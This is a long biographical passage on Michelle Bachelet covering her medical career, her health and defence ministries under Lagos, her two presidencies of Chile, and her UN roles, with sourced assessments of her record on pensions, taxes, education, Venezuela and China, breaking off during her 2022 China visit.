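# Michelle Bachelet: From Chilean President to UN High Commissioner for Human Rights

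## The offices she held, her medical training and her two ministries

Michelle Bachelet, born in Santiago in 1951, is a Chilean physician and Socialist politician. She was the first woman to become president of Chile, held that office twice, and served from 2018 to 2022 as the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's chief human rights official. She began her national career by leading two ministries under President Ricardo Lagos, who governed from 2000 to 2006 for the Concertación, the centre-left coalition that ran Chile from 1990 to 2010. What one can fairly expect of her in each job depends on the power it gave her, which varied a great deal.

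| Office | Dates | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of Health | March 2000 – January 2002 | Runs the ministry and the public health services. Serves at the president's pleasure; municipalities run the local clinics. |
| Minister of National Defence | January 2002 – October 2004 | Directs defence policy. The president, not the minister, appoints the commanders-in-chief. |
| President of Chile | March 2006 – March 2010; March 2014 – March 2018 | Appoints and dismisses ministers, sends bills to Congress and can mark them urgent. Needs votes in Congress and cannot serve two terms in a row. |
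| Executive Director of UN Women | September 2010 – March 2013 | Runs the UN body for gender equality, created in 2010. Relies mostly on voluntary money from governments and cannot bind them. |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | September 2018 – August 2022 | Investigates, reports and speaks publicly. Cannot compel a state or a company. |

The High Commissioner runs the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), a UN department in Geneva. Its staff can gather testimony, publish findings and advise governments, but they need a government's permission to enter its country. The Human Rights Council is a separate body of 47 states, which the UN General Assembly elects. It requests reports from OHCHR, sets up inquiries and votes on resolutions. Neither body is a court, and the Council has no means of enforcing its resolutions.

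### From medicine to military strategy

Bachelet entered medical school at the University of Chile in 1970. General Augusto Pinochet's coup of September 1973 interrupted her studies, and her father, an air force general who had refused to join it, died in custody six months later. In January 1975 secret police agents detained and tortured Bachelet and her mother. Bachelet then went into exile, first in Australia and later in East Germany.

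In East Germany, Bachelet worked in a neighbourhood clinic in Potsdam, learned German in Leipzig and resumed studying medicine in September 1978 at the Humboldt University of Berlin. Five months later she was allowed to return to Chile. Chile did not recognise her East German credits, so she resumed her course where she had left it and qualified in January 1983, more than twelve years after she had started.

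The military government then refused her a post as a general practitioner in the public sector on "political grounds". A scholarship from the Chilean medical association paid for her specialist training in paediatrics and public health at a Santiago children's hospital, which she finished with excellent grades. Although she is usually called a paediatrician, she never sat the certifying exam because she lacked the money. From 1986 to 1990 she headed the medical department of PIDEE, a foundation for children harmed under the dictatorship's states of emergency. After the return to democracy she worked as an epidemiologist in western Santiago and for the National AIDS Commission, and from 1994 to 1997 she advised the Ministry of Health.

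In 1996 Bachelet began studying military strategy at Chile's National Academy of Political and Strategic Studies. Pinochet still commanded the army, six years after leaving the presidency, and she was interested in the unresolved practical problem of how elected governments should deal with the armed forces. In *Los estudios comparados y la relación civil-militar*, written when she was a minister, she noted that research on the subject in Latin America had mostly dealt with the exit from authoritarian rule, and that its conclusions had strongly influenced political elites. She came first in a class of twelve at the academy, which earned her a presidential scholarship to the Inter-American Defense College in Washington. She completed the course in 1998 and went to work in the Defence Minister's office. Biographies usually also list a master's degree in military science from the army's War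 Academy, but the author's note to a lecture by Bachelet Jeria (2004) has "Magíster©", which in Chile often marks a candidate who has not yet received the degree.

### The clinic queues

Lagos made her health minister in March 2000. *Política de Salud en Chile* (Olavarría Gambi, 2011) draws on 36 interviews with people involved in health policy, who agreed that Lagos had wanted Hernán Sandoval, a public-health doctor and personal friend, but that the left of the coalition objected. To keep the balance between factions, the minister had to be a doctor, a woman and a member of Camilo Escalona's wing of the Socialist Party. According to one witness, Lagos hardly knew Bachelet and meant her to look after administration and the queues while Sandoval's team designed the reform of the health system.

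Bachelet made her name by tackling queues in public health care. Lagos gave her three months, or 90 days, to eliminate queues at the *consultorios*, the local primary care clinics, where people were getting up at five or six in the morning to stand in line for an appointment. The usual account wrongly says that he gave her 100 days to eliminate waiting lists in the public hospitals. It adds that she cut them by 90% and offered her resignation because some remained, but he turned it down. On 10 May 2000, in *Visita obras consultorio Dra. Ana María Yurisic* (2000), Lagos described his remedy, a telephone line on which patients could book. He said he had started with the clinics because they dealt with 85% of consultations. When a reporter told him that health professionals saw the crowding move to the hospitals, he answered that problems get solved one at a time.

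Bachelet had prepared for the order. In *Medidas para Enfrentar Enfermedades del Invierno* (2000), a transcript from the third day of the new government, Lagos describes a costed plan that she had sent him before taking office. It called for new staff and longer opening hours, but its funding was not yet settled. She had three months to change the daily operation of clinics that mostly belonged to the municipalities, which had run primary care since the dictatorship's reform of 1980.

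Hospital waiting lists were a separate problem with their own programme, which dated from 1996 and came under Fonasa, the public health insurer, according to an evaluation by Dipres, the government's budget office. When the deadline for the clinics had passed, the lists were still long. In July 2000, during an exchange about the shortage of specialists, a reporter cited to Lagos a figure from Socialist deputies that 200,000 people had been waiting six months or more for care. In April 2002 a patients' representative told him that some people waited two or three years for an operation, according to the transcript in *Palabras de S.E. el Presidente de la República D. Ricardo Lagos Escobar* (Lagos Escobar, 2002). Both remarks are hard to reconcile with a 90% cut in hospital waiting lists.

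The 90% figure for the clinic queues may be true, but it circulates without a baseline, a method or the name of whoever did the counting. It may well have started as the ministry's own estimate, since Lagos referred questions about progress to the minister during the campaign. A year later, in *Presidente Lagos estableció siete compromisos en salud para el 2001* (2001), he said the promise "was kept" but gave no number. He recalled in the same speech that he had threatened to replace the minister if it was not. The Chilean novelist Diamela Eltit wrote that Bachelet met the goal only in part, and an offer of resignation suggests the same. Bachelet seems to have improved access to the clinics quickly and visibly, but nobody has shown by how much.

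The figures for her first winter campaign were better, although they also came from the government. In the July 2000 *Intervención Ministra de Salud en que Informa resultados campaña de invierno*, Lagos (2000) credited the ministry with 1.6 million influenza vaccinations and with raising the number of extra beds, needed mainly for sick children, from 481 to 1,000. Patients of the *isapres*, Chile's private health insurers, occupied 13% of those beds because private hospitals had no room for them. The government was also divided over how much to rely on the private sector in its main health reform.

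### AUGE and the argument over who made it

AUGE, the plan for universal access with explicit guarantees, covers a list of conditions, originally 56. For each one, the law guarantees access to treatment, a maximum waiting time, a cap on what the patient pays, and a standard of quality. The guarantees bind the isapres as well as Fonasa, and patients can enforce them. Gallbladder surgery, for instance, was to take place within three months. If the public service missed a deadline, Fonasa had to pay for the care elsewhere. A pilot in 2002 covered three of the conditions: surgery for congenital heart defects, cancer in children under 15, and dialysis for kidney failure. Congress passed the law in 2004, and the full scheme began in July 2005.

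People who worked on the AUGE reform describe its origins differently from biographies, which often say it grew out of a study Bachelet made of the public system. In *20 años del AUGE desde sus actores* (Artaza Barrios and Yáñez Uribe, 2025), a volume of participants' memories, Sandoval traces the guarantees to a proposal he made to the medical association in 1991. His team took a plan to President Lagos in September 2000, and he replied, "Well, let's do it." Bachelet formally chaired the interministerial commission for which Sandoval's team worked, but in practice there were two heads, who disagreed.

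She wanted more money for public health care, secure jobs for its staff and better management, without competition between public and private providers. The health unions and the medical association were her natural allies. Sandoval was more willing to work with the isapres, provided the state regulated them more strictly. Sandoval recalls the ministry arguing that public hospitals could not deliver the guarantees on time, so the state would end up buying treatment from private clinics and the reform would indirectly privatise health care.

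That worry was partly justified. Every month, the health regulator, the Superintendencia de Salud (2026), still has to count the public-sector guarantees that have passed their deadline without treatment. Ximena Aguilera, who did the epidemiological studies for the reform and later became health minister, writes in the 2025 volume that waiting lists have grown for diseases AUGE does not cover. She also credits AUGE with better survival after heart attacks and lower mortality from several of the diseases it covers, which is much more than the existing system offered in 2001.

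*A golpes de autoridad* (Navarrete Yáñez, Olavarría Gambi and Figueroa Huencho, 2013) calls Bachelet the main obstacle to the reform in its early phase. On its account, she froze the proposals from Sandoval's team, and Lagos moved her to Defence in January 2002 so that the bills would reach Congress while there was still time to pass them. Her successor, Osvaldo Artaza, closed the working groups she had set up with the unions and got four bills through the lower house within about a year.

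The sources for this account have weaknesses. The two academic studies share an author and a research grant, so they are hardly independent. The interviews were anonymous and date from 2009, when Bachelet was president. Artaza himself edited the volume of memories, and the union leaders who described her departure as traumatic had lost the fight. Still, friends and opponents agree that she held 25 public assemblies around the country, consulted at length, and produced agreed health goals for the decade to 2010 but no bill. A former minister who was critical of the delay called the goals technically very solid. Credit for AUGE as a law belongs mainly to Lagos, Sandoval, Artaza and Pedro García, the minister who steered it through the Senate.

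As health minister, Bachelet authorised free distribution of the morning-after pill to victims of sexual abuse, despite opposition from the Catholic Church and conservative groups. Opponents went to court, and in 2001 the Supreme Court stopped the distribution.

### Defence, and the road to the candidacy

The move to Defence turned out very well for her, even if it was meant to sideline her. She was the first woman to hold the post in Chile, and a former political prisoner now responsible for the armed forces. *Signo de los tiempos* (2002) described her appointment as a return to democratic normality and noted that she had already formed one of her strongest military relationships with General Juan Emilio Cheyre, the army's new commander-in-chief.

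In June 2003 Cheyre declared that the military would "never again" subvert democracy. That week's headlines, collected by the Observatorio Cono Sur de Defensa y Fuerzas Armadas in *Informe Chile N°088* (2003), show support from the Christian Democrats, the navy and Joaquín Lavín, the right's leading presidential hopeful. Early in July a group of retired generals published a statement supporting Cheyre. Bachelet welcomed it in remarks that the observatory reprinted in *Informe Semanal Chile 90* (2003). She singled out its cautious admission of the responsibility that "may have remained" with the commanders of the time.

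The declaration was Cheyre's, though some biographies treat it as her achievement. She could not have ordered it, and until a constitutional reform in 2005 even the president could not dismiss a commander-in-chief on his own authority. But she could make such a step easier for Cheyre, and there is evidence that she did. In April 2003 the press carried allegations, which she has always denied, that she had been active in the 1980s in an armed group fighting Pinochet. A government spokesman told MercoPress, in *Another scandal for Mr. Lagos* (2003), that the opposition was going after the coalition's best-placed figures. Seven weeks before the declaration, the chiefs of the army, the air force and the police publicly supported her, according to the observatory's *Informe Semanal Chile 80* (2003). In November, for the thirtieth anniversary of the coup, her ministry took about 120 former prisoners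 and relatives to Dawson Island, once a prison camp in the far south, as La Nación, the Santiago daily, reported in *Bachelet no podrá viajar mañana a Isla Dawson* (2003). She missed the trip because of a foot injury.

Reconciliation had limits even with Cheyre. In September 2004 he complained that others involved in the past had managed to remake themselves while the army had not been able to, according to the observatory's *Informe Semanal Chile 145* (2004).

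The rest of her tenure combined her own policies with work already under way. Demining was mostly existing work. Chile had ratified the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, in 2001, before she arrived at the ministry, and she was responsible for carrying it out. In April 2003 the army destroyed 2,860 mines in the far south. Chilean troops served in peacekeeping missions in Cyprus and Bosnia, but the president decides whether to send soldiers abroad. Military pension reform and wider entry for women into the forces were more her own policies. Both are difficult to judge because accounts of her career seldom include how many women joined or what the pension changes saved.

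The post's effect on her popularity is clearer. In 1996 she ran for mayor of Las Condes, a rich district of Santiago, and came fourth with 2.35% of the vote; Lavín won with nearly 78%. She was still largely unknown when she became health minister. In mid-2002 she rode through flooded parts of Santiago on an amphibious military vehicle, and *Asumió Bachelet e hizo historia*, in the Buenos Aires paper La Nación, dated the public's affection for her from that ride. By 2003 polls ranked her as the best-regarded member of the government after Lagos. That October, *Ex-prisoner seen as Chilean president* (Dawn, 2003) placed her high on the list of possible candidates. By early 2004 she led both Lavín and Soledad Alvear, the Christian Democrats' favourite, in polls for the next presidential election.

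The order of events fits the view that her time as defence minister made her a candidate, though a poll ranking cannot show why people liked her. Eltit argues that Lagos dominated his government so completely that the Concertación had run short of other leaders. The two explanations are compatible. Bachelet left the ministry on 1 October 2004 to campaign, and in January 2005 the Socialist Party formally named her its candidate for the presidential election, which she won.

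## Two terms as president of Chile

Bachelet won the presidency twice, each time in a runoff. In January 2006 she took 53.5% of the vote against Sebastián Piñera of the centre-right. In December 2013, after two and a half years at UN Women, she beat the right's Evelyn Matthei with over 62%, though turnout was well below that of the first round. Her first government was the first from her coalition, the Concertación, to start with a majority in both chambers of Congress, but rebels left the coalition and the majority was gone by 2007. She returned to office in 2014 with a much longer list of promises and a broader coalition, the Nueva Mayoría, which included the Communist Party.

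Some issues, notably education and the voting system, came up in both of Bachelet's terms. She made more progress on them in her second term, although she was much more popular in her first.

### Pensions

Most Chilean workers save for old age in individual accounts managed by private companies. People who had worked informally or raised children at home often reached 65 with almost nothing in their accounts. Before 2008, a poor person without a pension could apply for a state assistance pension, but got it only if that year's budget could cover it. A second scheme guaranteed a minimum pension to people who had contributed for at least 20 years, which excluded many who needed it.

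In her first month, Bachelet asked a commission under Mario Marcel, a former budget director, to design a pension reform. The commission reported in July 2006, Congress approved the bill in January 2008, and she signed it that March. The law, *Ley 20255 Establece reforma previsional* (Ministerio del Trabajo y Previsión Social, 2008), created the Basic Solidarity Pension for people aged 65 or over who had no other pension, belonged to the poorest 60% of the population and had lived in Chile for at least 20 years since the age of 20, including four of the last five. From July 2009 it paid 75,000 pesos a month.

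People with a small pension of their own received a top-up, which the law defines by a formula:

top-up = B − (B ÷ C) × P

B is the basic pension, P is the person's own pension, and C is the ceiling (255,000 pesos from July 2011) at which the top-up falls to zero. Ignoring inflation adjustments, if the basic pension is 75,000 pesos a month, a woman with an annuity of 85,000 gets a top-up of 75,000 − (75,000 / 255,000) × 85,000 = 50,000 pesos, which brings her total pension income to 135,000. Someone who never saved gets 75,000. Each extra peso of her own pension adds about 71 centavos to her total, so she still gains by contributing. Under the old guarantee, an extra peso could add nothing.

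Marcel's commission had also wanted to raise women's retirement age from 60 to 65, the same as men's. The government's bill left that out, as Fajnzylber (2019) notes in *Chile's Solidarity Pillar*, a World Bank discussion paper. The bill did give women pensioners a bonus for each child they had borne.

The scheme started with the poorest 40% in July 2008 and reached the full 60% three years later. By July 2017 it was paying 1.15 million older people, 63% of them women. Fajnzylber reports a calculation by CEEL, a survey research centre, that 5.9% of older Chileans were poor when their solidarity payments counted as income, and 14.1% when they did not. This gap overstates the reform's effect, because the older schemes would still have paid something without it. For two decades before 2008, poverty among older people had run at about half the national rate. Official projections put the cost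 at 1.2% of GDP by 2025, of which about 0.8 points was new spending.

Early evaluations found smaller effects. In *First-Round Impacts of the 2008 Chilean Pension System Reform* (2011), Behrman and colleagues used surveys from 2006 and 2009 to estimate that the poor households the reform targeted gained about 2.4% in annual income. They found little sign that relatives cut back their own help. Recipients also seemed to spend a little more on food and medicine and to work slightly fewer hours, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Economists worried that a guaranteed pension would weaken the incentive to take formal jobs, where contributions are compulsory. Attanasio, Meghir and Otero, whose work Fajnzylber reviews, estimated that it cut formal participation by around 4.1% among workers over 40, a real but fairly small drop for a scheme of this reach.

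Later governments of the right and the left built on the reform. Under Piñera, a law of December 2019 raised both the basic pension and the ceiling by 50% in stages, according to the Subsecretaría de Previsión Social (2020). In January 2022, *Ley 21419 Crea la Pensión Garantizada Universal* (Ministerio del Trabajo y Previsión Social, 2022) replaced the old-age benefits with a Universal Guaranteed Pension. Gabriel Boric's government improved that pension with *Ley 21735 Crea un nuevo sistema mixto de pensiones* (Ministerio del Trabajo y Previsión Social, 2025). Bachelet's formula is no longer used, but the state still pays a pension to old people who never managed to save for one.

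### Copper money and taxes

Copper prices were high in Bachelet's first years, and by mid-2006 the state had a surplus of more than US$6 billion. Politicians in her coalition wanted to spend it on health and education. She kept the surplus policy inherited from Lagos and in 2007 created the Economic and Social Stabilization Fund, a sovereign wealth fund for surpluses above 1% of GDP.

In January 2009, during the global financial crisis, the government drew on these savings for a stimulus of over US$4 billion, which combined public works, tax relief, investment in the state copper company Codelco and cash for low-income families. Chile still had a recession, with the economy shrinking by 1% that year and unemployment rising to nearly 11%. But the official poverty rate fell from 13.7% in November 2006 to 11.5% in November 2009, while the slump continued. The stimulus probably helped, although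 a poverty survey cannot separate its effect from that of the new pensions or the good years before the crisis.

In her second term, Bachelet needed permanent revenue to fund permanent spending, above all on free university tuition. The tax reform that Congress passed in September 2014 raised the corporate rate from 20% to 25% or 27%, depending on the regime a company chose. It also introduced taxes on carbon emissions and some diesel vehicles, and lowered the top personal rate from 40% to 35%. The finance ministry aimed to raise 3.02% of GDP a year, with 2.5 points from the tax changes and 0.52 from less evasion, and expected to reach the full amount by 2018.

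The tax reform fell well short of its goal of raising 3% of GDP. Fuentes and Vergara (2020), of the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a think tank that favours free markets, found that tax revenue rose from 18.3% of GDP in 2014 to 19.6% in 2018, an increase of 1.3 points. This is only a rough measure of what the reform raised, because growth and copper prices also affect revenue, but correcting for them would have to more than double the figure to reach 3 points. Personal income tax still raised just 1.4% of GDP, the lowest share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that Chile had joined in 2010.

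Economic growth averaged a little under 2% a year in Bachelet's second term, down from 3.3% in her first, which included a recession. Critics blamed her reforms, saying that higher and more complicated taxes had driven investment away. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018), a conservative foundation, added that public debt had risen from 12% to 24% of GDP and that in July 2017 Chile had its first credit downgrade in 25 years. Bachelet's supporters blamed the fall in copper prices and pointed out that forecasts improved once copper recovered, even though her tax law was still in force.

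The economist Klaus Schmidt-Hebbel tested the copper explanation by looking at Chile's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. They were only marginally worse than under Piñera, because oil and other imports had become cheaper too, and he concluded that Bachelet's reforms and way of governing had probably held growth back. This is better evidence than a forecast, but low copper prices also discourage mining companies from investing, and cheap oil makes up for only part of that. The Ministerio de Hacienda acknowledged that the corporate tax rise would make capital more expensive and so affect investment, but expected good use of the money to outweigh this in the long run. Cheaper copper and her government's actions very likely both slowed growth, but this evidence doesn't establish how much each contributed.

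José Antonio Kast, the conservative who became president in March 2026, has partly reversed the tax rise. His Reconstruction Law lowers the corporate rate in steps from 27% to 23% by 2029, which is still three points above the rate Bachelet inherited. The Senate passed the cut by 26 votes to 24, according to La Prensa Austral's *Reconstrucción* (2026), and the Constitutional Court raised no objection to it, as El Pingüino reported in *Gobierno promulgará este viernes la Ley de Reconstrucción* (2026).

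### From the school protests to free tuition

Seven weeks into Bachelet's first term, secondary school students began protesting for better public education, on a scale Chile had not seen in three decades. In June 2006 she appointed an 81-member advisory committee that included students, teachers, school owners, rectors and clergy. The committee reported in December, and in August 2009 she signed a law creating a schools inspectorate and an agency for education quality. But students protested again from 2011 to 2013, during Piñera's presidency, now demanding free education and an end to profit-making.

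Bachelet took up both demands in her second campaign and promised free education at every level within six years. Her first plan for free higher education, in 2015, would have covered students from the poorer half of the population, but only at institutions that met the government's conditions. The Constitutional Court struck down large parts of the plan because it regarded denying free tuition to equally poor students at other institutions as discrimination. What was left still allowed about 200,000 students from low-income families to study without paying, though some of them would have gone to university anyway.

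In January 2018 Congress made free tuition permanent for the poorest 60%, with votes from the conservative opposition, and created a regulator to police quality and profit-making. Her government also began moving public schools out of municipal control and phasing out the fees that parents paid at state-subsidised schools. The reforms fell short of the universal free education she had promised, but free tuition was a large change from 2013, when most of these students would have needed a loan, a grant or their parents' money.

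Free tuition has outlasted three changes of government but is under some pressure. In October 2026, Kast's finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, said the government would cross-check recipients' data for fraud (24 Horas, *Gratuidad también entre las medidas a evaluar por el Gobierno*, 2026). The same month, the rector of the Catholic University complained to Congress about budget cuts and the funding gaps that free tuition leaves (T13, *Presupuesto 2027*, 2026). Student debt also remains. By 20 October, more than 2,000 defaulters on state-backed loans had signed up for one of the rescheduling offers in Kast's Reconstruction Law (Gálvez, *Más de 2 mil morosos del CAE*, 2026).

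### Transantiago and the earthquake

The worst failure of Bachelet's first term was the launch of Transantiago, an overhaul of the capital's public transport that Lagos's government had designed. Her government launched it in February 2007. Passengers, the press and the opposition condemned it almost unanimously, and she dismissed her transport minister. She had the power to postpone the launch and evidently had doubts, since she said that April that wrong information had led her to go ahead against her "instincts".

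Congress refused to fund the bus system in November 2007, and the government borrowed US$400 million from the Inter-American Development Bank. The Constitutional Court ruled in September 2008 that the loan was unconstitutional. Bachelet then used an emergency clause in the constitution that lets a president spend up to 2% of the budget, and she used it again two months later when Congress again refused funding. This kept the buses running, but without a reliable majority in Congress she could not fix the system quickly.

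On 27 February 2010, less than two weeks before Bachelet was due to leave office, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 and the tsunamis that followed killed more than 500 people. The earthquake struck at 3:34 on a Saturday morning and cut off electricity, telephones and the internet in most of the country. Bachelet declared a state of catastrophe, but sent troops to the worst-hit areas only on Sunday afternoon, after looting had broken out. Critics said she should have acted sooner. Part of the delay was due to the blackout, which made it hard for the government to find out how bad things were.

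### Civil unions and abortion

Bachelet made Piñera's civil union bill a priority when she returned to office. Congress passed it in January 2015, and it took effect that October. The law let couples of the same or opposite sex inherit from each other, claim pension benefits and make medical decisions for one another. About 1,600 couples signed up within a day. In 2017 Bachelet sent Congress a bill for same-sex marriage, which became law under Piñera in December 2021.

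It was harder to legalize abortion, which the dictatorship had banned in all circumstances in 1989. Bachelet's law allows it in three cases: when the pregnancy endangers the woman's life, when the fetus cannot survive, and after rape, generally up to 12 weeks. Congress approved the bill in mid-2017, opponents challenged it, and the Constitutional Court upheld it by six votes to four. Bachelet signed it in September, six months before her term ended.

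### The voting system and the constitution

Pinochet's regime had left Chile with the binomial system, under which each district elected two members of Congress. Parties ran in lists, and the leading list took both seats only if it won at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. If one list won 60% of the vote and the next won 35%, each got one seat, because 60 is less than twice 35. The second list therefore got half the seats with about a third of the vote. Smaller parties outside the two big coalitions rarely won any seats.

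In 2005 Bachelet had promised to end the binomial electoral system, but she did not manage it in her first term. In January 2015 Congress replaced it with proportional representation in larger districts, most with several more seats. In a five-seat district, lists with 60% and 35% of the vote would now win three seats and two. The law also required that women make up at least 40% of candidates. It enlarged the Chamber of Deputies from 120 to 155 members and the Senate from 38 to 50, in two steps. In 2017, at the first election under the new rules, several new parties entered Congress and the two old blocs, including Bachelet's own, lost their dominance. Chile used the same system for the congressional elections of 2021 and 2025.

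Bachelet failed to replace the 1980 constitution. She announced the plan in April 2015, and in 2016 her government held local meetings around the country to gather proposals, but few people came. She sent Congress a draft only in the last week of her term, and it did not follow all of the meetings' recommendations. By then it had no realistic chance of passing, and her government was responsible for the delay. Piñera let it lapse. Later attempts to replace the constitution also failed, as voters rejected drafts in 2022 and 2023.

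### Caval and the approval ratings

Early in 2015 the press reported on a property deal by Caval, a company linked to Bachelet's son and daughter-in-law. She said she had known nothing about it. The affair hurt her badly because she had campaigned against privilege. Her support dropped sharply just as she was trying to pass the most ambitious part of her programme.

She responded by appointing a commission on corruption and conflicts of interest under the economist Eduardo Engel, and this time the recommendations led to laws fairly quickly. Politicians who break the rules on campaign spending or transparency can now lose their seats and be barred from the next two elections. The electoral service, which checks campaigns, gained constitutional autonomy and no longer answers to the government.

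Bachelet's approval was 35% in September 2007, amid anger over Transantiago, but a record 84% when she left office in March 2010. In her second term, it fell to 15% in August 2016, at that point the lowest for any president since 1990, and recovered to 39% by the time she left in 2018. The 84% and 39% figures are the safest to compare because both come from the same pollster, Adimark.

Such polls are good evidence of how much political support she had at the time, but poor evidence of how well she governed. Her rating doubled between September 2008 and March 2010, while the economy contracted, and it peaked days after an earthquake response that many people thought too slow. The stimulus and a calm manner in a crisis may well have won people over, but a national rating cannot separate their effects. The pension law, which has the best evidence behind it, dates from a period when most Chileans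 did not approve of her. Her popularity also did not transfer to Eduardo Frei, her coalition's candidate to succeed her in 2010, who lost to Piñera while her own ratings were close to their highest.

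## UN Women, the UN human rights office and the 2026 bid for Secretary-General

Bachelet took a UN post after each of her presidencies, and in 2026 she sought to become Secretary-General. Each time, she depended on governments for money, access or votes.

### UN Women

The UN General Assembly created UN Women in July 2010 by merging four small bodies. The best known, UNIFEM, paid for women's projects in poorer countries. The Division for the Advancement of Women served intergovernmental meetings, a special adviser's office worked on gender equality within the UN, and INSTRAW, an institute in Santo Domingo, did research and training. The four bodies had overlapping jobs, and none had much money or rank. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed Bachelet to head UN Women that September, and it started work in January 2011.

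The UN wanted UN Women to have at least US$500 million a year, about double what the four bodies had spent between them. It received only US$200 million to US$240 million a year in 2011 and 2012. Nearly all of this came from voluntary contributions, and many of the usual donors were cutting their budgets after the financial crisis. As a former president, Bachelet could get a hearing from finance ministers, but she couldn't require their governments to contribute. UN Women reached the target only around 2019, long after she had left.

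Her clearest success there was diplomatic. UN Women supports the Commission on the Status of Women, a body of 45 states that meets every March and tries to agree on a text by consensus. In 2012, when the theme was rural women, the talks collapsed, largely over reproductive rights. The theme for 2013 was violence against women, on which the commission had failed to agree ten years before. Bachelet spent the months before the meeting lobbying governments. Egypt proposed letting each state apply the text according to its own laws and customs, which would have made most of it meaningless, but dropped the demand on the last night. The agreed text urged states not to use custom, tradition or religion to avoid their obligations.

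The agreement is not legally binding, and the delegations that gave way deserve part of the credit. Still, a second failure in a row would have seriously damaged UN Women, which was still new. On 15 March 2013, the day the commission adopted the text, Bachelet announced that she was leaving. She then returned to Chile to run for president.

### Speaking out or getting in

A High Commissioner can embarrass a government in public or try to persuade it in private, but using one method can undermine the other. A government may respond to a harsh report by refusing visas to the people who wrote it. If a High Commissioner keeps quiet to get a visa, the government may use her reputation to improve its own. Bachelet's predecessor, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, preferred blunt criticism. He left after one term, telling his staff that a second might involve "bending a knee in supplication".

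Bachelet put more faith in dialogue. When a report covers many countries, no single government can shut the office out. In June 2021, OHCHR published a report on racial justice that drew on more than 190 deaths of people of African descent at the hands of police. The Human Rights Council responded by setting up a panel of experts on law enforcement. Venezuela and China were harder tests of her approach because she wanted something from the governments she was investigating.

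### Venezuela

The Human Rights Council asked for a report on Venezuela in September 2018, the month Bachelet took office, so she had to publish one in mid-2019 whether or not President Nicolás Maduro let her into the country. Maduro admitted both her staff, who spent twelve days there in March 2019, and Bachelet herself, who visited from 19 to 21 June. She met Maduro, opposition members of parliament and about 200 victims. In *Bachelet briefs Human Rights Council about Venezuela* (2019), she called her visit the first official mission there by a High Commissioner. The report came out two weeks after her visit.

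For *Human rights in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019), OHCHR interviewed 558 people, including victims, witnesses, doctors, lawyers and former soldiers. Its staff conducted 460 interviews in eight countries outside Venezuela and 98 remotely. They checked the accounts against each other and against medical reports, videos and official documents, though Venezuela had published few statistics since 2015.

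The most serious findings concerned killings by the security forces, which the authorities recorded as deaths from "resistance to authority". OHCHR compared the government's counts with its own and those of two Venezuelan monitoring groups.

| Deaths | Government's count | Other count |
|---|---|---|
| "Resistance to authority", 2018 | 5,287 | at least 7,523 (monitoring group) |
| "Resistance to authority", January to May 2019 | 1,569, up to 19 May | at least 2,124 (monitoring group) |
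| At demonstrations, 2018 | 0 | 14 (monitoring group) |
| At demonstrations, January to May 2019 | 29 | 66 (OHCHR) |

OHCHR suspected that many of the "resistance" deaths were executions. It spoke to the families of 20 young men whom a police unit called the Special Action Forces had killed. The families all gave similar accounts, in which masked men arrived in black pickups without number plates, separated the young man from his relatives and shot him, then planted weapons or drugs and fired into the walls to fake a gunfight. OHCHR also gathered details on 135 people detained arbitrarily since 2014. Most had suffered torture or other ill-treatment, including electric shocks and suffocation with plastic bags.

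In its official reply, the Government of Venezuela (2019) called the report "selective" and "openly biased". It complained mainly that 82% of the interviews took place abroad, although OHCHR had visited prisons, hospitals and food markets inside the country. It also said that food was widely available in the shops OHCHR saw, that no one had died because of the power cuts, and that OHCHR had played down the harm from American sanctions. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, Bachelet defended her methods before the Council, saying she had heard from victims on both the government and opposition sides.

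The complaint about the interviews has some merit. People who have fled a country are more likely than others to have suffered there, and OHCHR conducted none of the 558 interviews face to face in Venezuela because, it said, many sources feared reprisals. But the objection does not apply to the figure of 5,287 killings, which came from the government. On sanctions, OHCHR had written that the economy was already in crisis before the first broad sanctions in August 2017, and that the latest sanctions were making it worse. The government replied that oil income had collapsed after 2014, which explains part of the earlier slump but also means that sanctions did not start it.

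Bachelet kept her access to Venezuela after criticising Maduro, at least at first. The government accepted a small OHCHR team in Caracas, promised it full access to detention centres and agreed to ten visits by UN experts over two years. It also released 22 detainees around the time her report appeared. In September 2019 a vice-minister was still attacking the report at the Council, according to the Venezuelan Foreign Ministry's *Venezuela responds to the report of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2019). But Bachelet (2019), in *Human Rights Council, 42nd Session*, announced that her team was back in Caracas and that the government was willing to continue with its commitments.

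Other states wanted more than cooperation, and on 27 September 2019 the Council set up an independent fact-finding mission, separate from OHCHR, to document abuses since 2014. The vote was 19 to 7 with 21 abstentions, and Venezuela's ambassador called the mission a "hostile initiative", as Caracas Chronicles reported in *UN Approves Independent Fact-Finding Mission for Venezuela* (2019). The day before, the Council had passed a milder resolution with Venezuela's support, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Maduro's government evidently preferred working with Bachelet to dealing with investigators it had not invited. A year later the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Venezuelan authorities had committed crimes against humanity.

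Human Rights Watch welcomed her "strong report" in *Ensuring Accountability in Venezuela is Key to End Rights Crisis* (2019). Human Rights Watch (2022) later complained that her public statements on Venezuela had been "remarkably mild", though it granted that her office in Caracas had supported some victims. These judgements can both be right, since the report was severe and she spoke more gently once she had staff in the country to protect.

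### China

From 2017, China detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in the north-western region of Xinjiang, in what it called vocational education and training centres. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, puts the number at more than a million. In September 2018, days after becoming High Commissioner, Bachelet asked for unrestricted access to all regions of China, according to *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders. China invited her to visit, but the two sides did not agree on terms until March 2022, partly because of the pandemic.

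OHCHR meanwhile worked on an assessment of Xinjiang from outside the region. In September 2021 Bachelet told the Human Rights Council that she had no progress to report on access and that her office was finalising the text. That December a spokesman said it would be published within weeks, but it was still unpublished when she visited China the following spring.

Bachelet's six-day visit to China in May 2022 was the first by a High Commissioner in 17 years. She spoke to President Xi Jinping by video and met the foreign minister, Wang Yi, in person. She spent two days in Xinjiang, where she saw a prison in Kashgar and a school that had been one of the training centres.

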